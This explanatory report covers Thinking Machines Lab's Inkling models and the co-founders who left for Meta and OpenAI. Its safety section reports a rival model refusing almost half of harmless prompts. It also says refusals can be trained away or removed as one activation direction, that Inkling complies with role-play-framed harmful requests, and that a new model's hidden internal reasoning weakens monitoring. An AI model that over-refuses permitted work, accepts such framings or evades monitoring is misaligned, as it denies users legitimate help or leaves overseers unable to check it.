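Every model scores about the same on StrongREJECT, but scores differ on FORTRESS, where Inkling does well. It resists most of the adversarial prompts and still answers nearly all the harmless ones, whereas Claude Fable 5 resists more but apparently refuses almost half the harmless ones. MiniMax M2.7, an open-weights model that appears only in the comparison for Inkling-Small, beat Inkling on the adversarial prompts with a score of 86.3%.

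All of these numbers describe the model as Thinking Machines shipped it, but the company acknowledges that anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. It therefore trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and ran them on its tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking ability. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new help compared with existing open-weights models. This is the most relevant experiment for an open release, but the company has published its conclusion without the scores.

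Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse
- Handshake AI simulated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or eating disorders
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested

According to the company's summary, none found that Inkling would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weights models, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than theirs. The model card rates Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities" on loss of control. Inkling's main acknowledged weakness is that it sometimes goes along with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play. The company advises developers to add filters that catch such exchanges, which will help honest developers but won't stop a malicious one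 from misusing the model.

In *Inkling*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and thought the accompanying document on training data contained almost nothing of interest. This criticism is fair, since the company promised to share its safety methods. Outsiders can learn which kinds of test it ran but cannot check the most important results.

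Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add risk beyond what other open-weights models already pose. That is a reasonable standard for one release, because withholding Inkling would not take the other models off the internet. But if every developer uses it, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the total risk can grow even if no single release adds much. The company accepts that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

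### Opening the weights in stages

Thinking Machines' case for open weights follows from its essay. Open models let more people develop AI, and they let outsiders inspect and revise the choices made in training. They also help safety research. Researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. In some models, refusing depends on a single direction in the network's internal activity, which anyone with the weights can remove.

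Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges the objection that released model weights can be misused. Release is irreversible, and criminals can download a model as easily as anyone else. The lab's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser in 2026. Defenders could use such a model to find and patch flaws early, but attackers could use it to exploit the many systems that nobody has patched yet. The company does not claim to know which effect would be larger, and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

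Thinking Machines plans to widen access to a model in stages and watch what happens. A limited group first uses the model through the company's servers, then the public does, with monitoring. Next, users can fine-tune the model through a service such as Tinker, which lets them change its behaviour while the company keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who abuses this access. Vetted defenders and safety researchers get deeper access along the way. The last stage is to publish the weights, though the company says a model doesn't have to reach that stage.

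According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. OpenAI released the model in stages that year, then gradually moved away from open releases.

Thinking Machines also hopes to make some models safer to release openly by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon consists of specific protocols and findings that a model learns from particular documents. In early experiments, filtering out those documents reduced dangerous knowledge without harming other abilities. The company acknowledges that a capable enough model might work out the missing facts for itself. Filtering also looks less promising for hacking, because the dangerous skill is so close to ordinary programming.

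The staged plan's weak point is that the company has not yet said what evidence would move a model to the next stage or what would stop it. The company has promised a more detailed framework.

On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small with closed weights and let anyone use and fine-tune it through Tinker. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), the company intended to publish the weights "next week", once outside safety testing was complete. This is more cautious than publishing everything at once, but the public could fine-tune the model before the outside testers had finished, and the company announced a date for the weights before it had all the results. A week also gives defenders very little time to find and fix problems.

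It is also becoming harder for the company to rely on comparisons with other open models. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the new model 31 points on its index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and said it would become the highest-scoring open-weights model from outside China if its weights were released. The company can still point to stronger Chinese models, but its own is no longer far behind them.

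Hardware is also a smaller obstacle than it was. Even in compressed form, the original Inkling needs 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it has to run on several data-centre chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), published on 20 November, presents an open-weights model that runs on a laptop. It is weaker, solving 48.2% of the tasks on a software engineering test, compared with 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small. It also passes each piece of text through its middle layers three times, so it does more of its reasoning internally and writes less of it down. Written reasoning is one of the main things people use to monitor a model, and the announcement includes a study of how this design affects monitoring.

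### Schulman on how much time there is

Releasing models in stages works only if defenders can keep up with them, and that depends on how fast AI improves. Schulman discussed the pace of AI progress in September 2026 on a podcast panel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel opened by asking what technical obstacle would be the most likely explanation if superintelligence isn't everywhere in 2036.

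Schulman answered that people still have many advantages over models. Each new model catches up in some areas, but its weakest abilities, especially judgement and checking its own work, hold back the rest. He described a cycle in which people greet a new model as AGI, then after a month or so it "starts to feel dumb". He thought this might repeat more times than people expect. He said a model can write far more code than a researcher without making that researcher 100 times more productive, and that such bottlenecks were for now preventing explosive growth in capabilities.

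Patel had asked for the best explanation of a slow outcome, so most of Schulman's answer is not a forecast. Only his remarks about current research describe what he thought was already happening, and they are no guarantee about the next few years. In May 2024, while still at OpenAI, he had told Patel that if AGI arrived much sooner than expected, companies might need to slow down training and deployment until they were confident they could handle it safely, and that they would have to coordinate to do so. Thinking Machines' plan for staged access covers its own releases and does not provide for slowing down together with competitors.

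## Departures from Thinking Machines Lab to Meta and OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Schulman and Murati are the only co-founders still at Thinking Machines. The other four left between October 2025 and July 2026, Tulloch for Meta and the other three for OpenAI. By the end of September 2026, three of those four had left their new employers too.

### Meta's bid and Tulloch's move

In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered to buy Thinking Machines. Murati refused, as Sutskever had when Meta tried to buy SSI. Zuckerberg then approached more than a dozen of her employees, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Reuters.

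The technology news site TNW's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts Zuckerberg's bid for Thinking Machines Lab at roughly $1 billion. That seems very low, since Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June 2025 that investors had put in close to $2 billion, valuing the company at $10 billion before the new money. Zuckerberg may have made the bid before that round, or the $1 billion figure may be wrong.

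Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta before he joined OpenAI in 2023. The Journal reported that Meta offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, assuming full payment of bonuses and stock. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous".

Tulloch turned down Meta's offer, but in October 2025 he told colleagues that he was going there. Thinking Machines said he was leaving for "personal reasons". The press has attached the $1.5 billion figure to him ever since, as in Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*, but that was the most he could have earned from the offer he declined. Nobody has disclosed what he eventually accepted.

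### Zoph's dismissal and return to OpenAI

On Wednesday 14 January 2026, Murati posted on X that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer. His replacement, Soumith Chintala, had come from Meta and had created PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks. Less than an hour later, OpenAI confirmed that it was rehiring Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz (Çıtak, *OpenAI rehires top talent as Murati’s $12B startup loses co-founders*, 2026). Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup*, 2026).

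Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory, cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The same article quotes a memo in which Simo told OpenAI employees, "We do not share these concerns." The Information reported instead that Murati told a staff meeting the reasons were poor performance and talking to competitors, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider judge the allegations.

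The two companies also gave different accounts of the sequence of events. According to Simo's memo, Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and she fired him on Wednesday. A source with knowledge of the matter told WIRED that Murati dismissed him before she knew he was going to OpenAI, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*. Both accounts can be true, since Murati could have known he might leave without knowing where he would go. Simo's "several weeks" also implies OpenAI was discussing the hires before that Monday, which fits the complaint about talking to competitors.

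Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) reports Zoph's position that Murati acted only after he had given notice. That is a stronger claim than Simo made in her memo, where she wrote that he was only "considering" it.

Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message while Murati was still addressing the staff meeting, which reportedly surprised her. Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, left the next day. According to The Information, four of the five people who left that week went to OpenAI. Veeravalli describes an earlier dispute inside the company over its direction and who controlled technical decisions, and reports that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were already in talks with OpenAI and Meta.

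### How many had left by May 2026

Meta kept hiring in the spring. Joshua Gross, a software engineer who had worked at both OpenAI and Meta, helped build Tinker and then joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in March to lead engineering teams. Meta had set up that division in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak also went to Meta. Devendra Chaplot left for Musk's xAI in March.

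Press counts of the departures vary. On 21 April, TNW counted five founding members at Meta, three at OpenAI and one at xAI. Those nine people are about a fifth of the founding team of 42, although TNW concluded that Thinking Machines had lost most of the team it was built around.

Three weeks later, Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) reported that 13 of the 42 had left, seven for Meta, five for OpenAI and one for xAI. Some of the extra four may have left during those three weeks. Earlier reports may have missed others, since Business Insider checked LinkedIn profiles and spoke to four sources. The article also mentions an eighth Meta recruit, a prominent researcher whom the count excludes because they were not on the founding team.

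Weng's departure in July brought the total to at least 14 of the 42.

### The co-founders' later moves

At OpenAI, Zoph reported to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to Zoph. Zoph had run post-training during his first stint there, but now he was head of enterprise sales, according to *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026). His job included selling Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to businesses. He left in June 2026, after five months.

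Weng announced in July that she was stepping down from Thinking Machines. She said the constant stress and heavy workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain". She had considered a narrower role there but decided against it, and wanted to stay in AI with work that was "more predictable" and "scoped". Murati replied that she was glad Weng was putting her health first. TNW's *She left the AI race over her health* reports that Weng made the announcement on a Tuesday and that OpenAI confirmed on the Wednesday that it was rehiring her, although its headline puts two days between the events.

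The Information reported that Weng's job at OpenAI is to work on recursive self-improvement. TNW finds it ironic that she asked for something calmer and then took on one of the most contested problems in the field. The job may still be calmer, since a research post can have a narrow scope even when its subject is large, and Weng would no longer have a company to help run. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether she will work on making such systems safe, more capable, or both.

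In August, Metz left OpenAI after seven months and joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, where he reports to Wang. TNW's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* notes that he has not publicly explained that move or the one in January. On 26 August, Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice-president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). He had spent six years at Google before he first joined OpenAI.

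Tulloch resigned from Meta in September, less than a year after arriving and a day after the company launched a personal AI agent called Muse. The Journal reported that he was going to Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the story, and his website still listed him at Meta.

The table gives each co-founder's most recently reported employer as of early December 2026. The original roles come from *Thinking Machines*, a page published by Lightspeed, one of the company's investors.

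| Co-founder | Original role | Left Thinking Machines | Moves since | Latest reported employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Still there | None | Thinking Machines |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | Still there | None | Thinking Machines |
| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | January 2026 | OpenAI until June 2026, Google DeepMind from August | Google DeepMind |
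| Luke Metz | Co-founder | January 2026 | OpenAI until August 2026, then Meta | Meta |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | October 2025 | Meta until September 2026 | Anthropic (unconfirmed) |

Meta and OpenAI had trouble keeping these people too. Neither company held on to Tulloch, Zoph or Metz for a full year.

### Why they left

Of the four co-founders who left, only Weng has given a detailed public reason. For the others, the explanations come from journalists, recruiters and anonymous insiders.

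Pay is the best-supported explanation for the departures. Four sources told Business Insider that people left because of the size of rival offers and the "one-year cliff", a common start-up rule under which employees receive no shares until they have worked for 12 months, then get a first block and the rest monthly. One founding member who had left said, "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down," and that some offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years.

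Ordinary employees were getting offers too. Sam Agre, who co-founded a recruiting firm, said he had resorted to messaging them with subject lines advertising $1.5 million in cash "and up". Thinking Machines Lab's careers page listed engineering salaries of $350,000 to $475,000.

The one-year vesting cliff fits the departures in spring 2026, about a year after the company's public launch. It fits Tulloch's departure less well, because he left eight months after the launch, unless he had started work well before it.

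TNW's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* doubts that pay explains everything, because the founders already held shares in a company whose valuation was rising. But those shares were risky and hard to sell. Kahn and Goldman note that researchers at Google and Meta could sometimes turn stock into cash within months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about going public within a year or two. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, some researchers also worry that AI will automate much of their work and end their bargaining power. Researchers with that worry have good reason to take the money now.

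Kahn and Goldman also suggest computing power as a reason for the departures. The big companies buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, and a young lab may struggle to get enough for its research. This is plausible, and Axios reports that top researchers in general say they care about access to computing power. But no report names anyone who left Thinking Machines because of it.

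There is slightly more evidence that unclear product plans played a part. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman about "frustrations about the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going", but said the company had recently resolved these problems. Kahn and Goldman saw another hint in OpenAI's decision to put the three returning staff under Simo, who was in charge of products, instead of under its head of research. Zoph's sales job fits that reading, but he left it after five months for a research post at Google.

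The most hostile explanation is that OpenAI wanted to damage a competitor. Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation in January, and the former OpenAI researcher suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt the fundraising, because investors dislike it when founders leave. The Information reported that some of the company's investors were "rattled". That shows the departures did some damage, but not that OpenAI intended it. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to hire three people who had already worked on its models.

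This former researcher is the source for the fundraising theory and the complaints about product direction, and also told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". Much of the published explanation for the January departures therefore comes from one anonymous person who used to work for one of the two companies involved. Business Insider's sources independently support only the explanation about pay.

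Money probably explains most of the departures to Meta. The January departures seem to have been caused by both money and a quarrel among the company's leaders, given the accounts of a dispute over technical control and of Murati's loss of trust in Zoph. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* says that AI founders are often researchers at heart and are less attached to running a company, which may be a broader reason for several of these departures. Weng's wish for a more limited role fits this explanation well.

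### Growth and funding despite the departures

Thinking Machines grew throughout this period. It launched with about 30 researchers, and by May 2026 it employed over 150 people, according to Business Insider's source. Besides Chintala, it recruited Kenny Yu from Meta's TBD Lab, the small team at the centre of Meta's superintelligence effort. Carina Hong, who runs the start-up Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines tried harder than any other company to poach her researchers.

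In March the company advertised for someone to redesign how it distributes shares, so that it could "attract and retain highly sought-after talent". This suggests its managers also saw pay as part of the problem.

Several of the people who left had experience training the most capable models, which few people have, so headcount is a poor measure of what the company lost. The company still released Inkling in July, after three co-founders had left, and two more models in November, after Weng had also left.

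The departures' effect on the company's finances is less clear. In November 2025 it was reportedly seeking $5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. By early September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* described talks for a round of $1 billion or more at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment, with Accel, an existing investor, in talks to lead. That would still be about four times the valuation Bloomberg reported in June 2025. The departures may have lowered the valuation, but so could many other things, and no investor has publicly blamed the departures.

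The new round does not seem to have closed. Sacra's company profile *Thinking Machines* covers the November 2026 launch of Inkling 2 Small and still lists the total raised as $2 billion.
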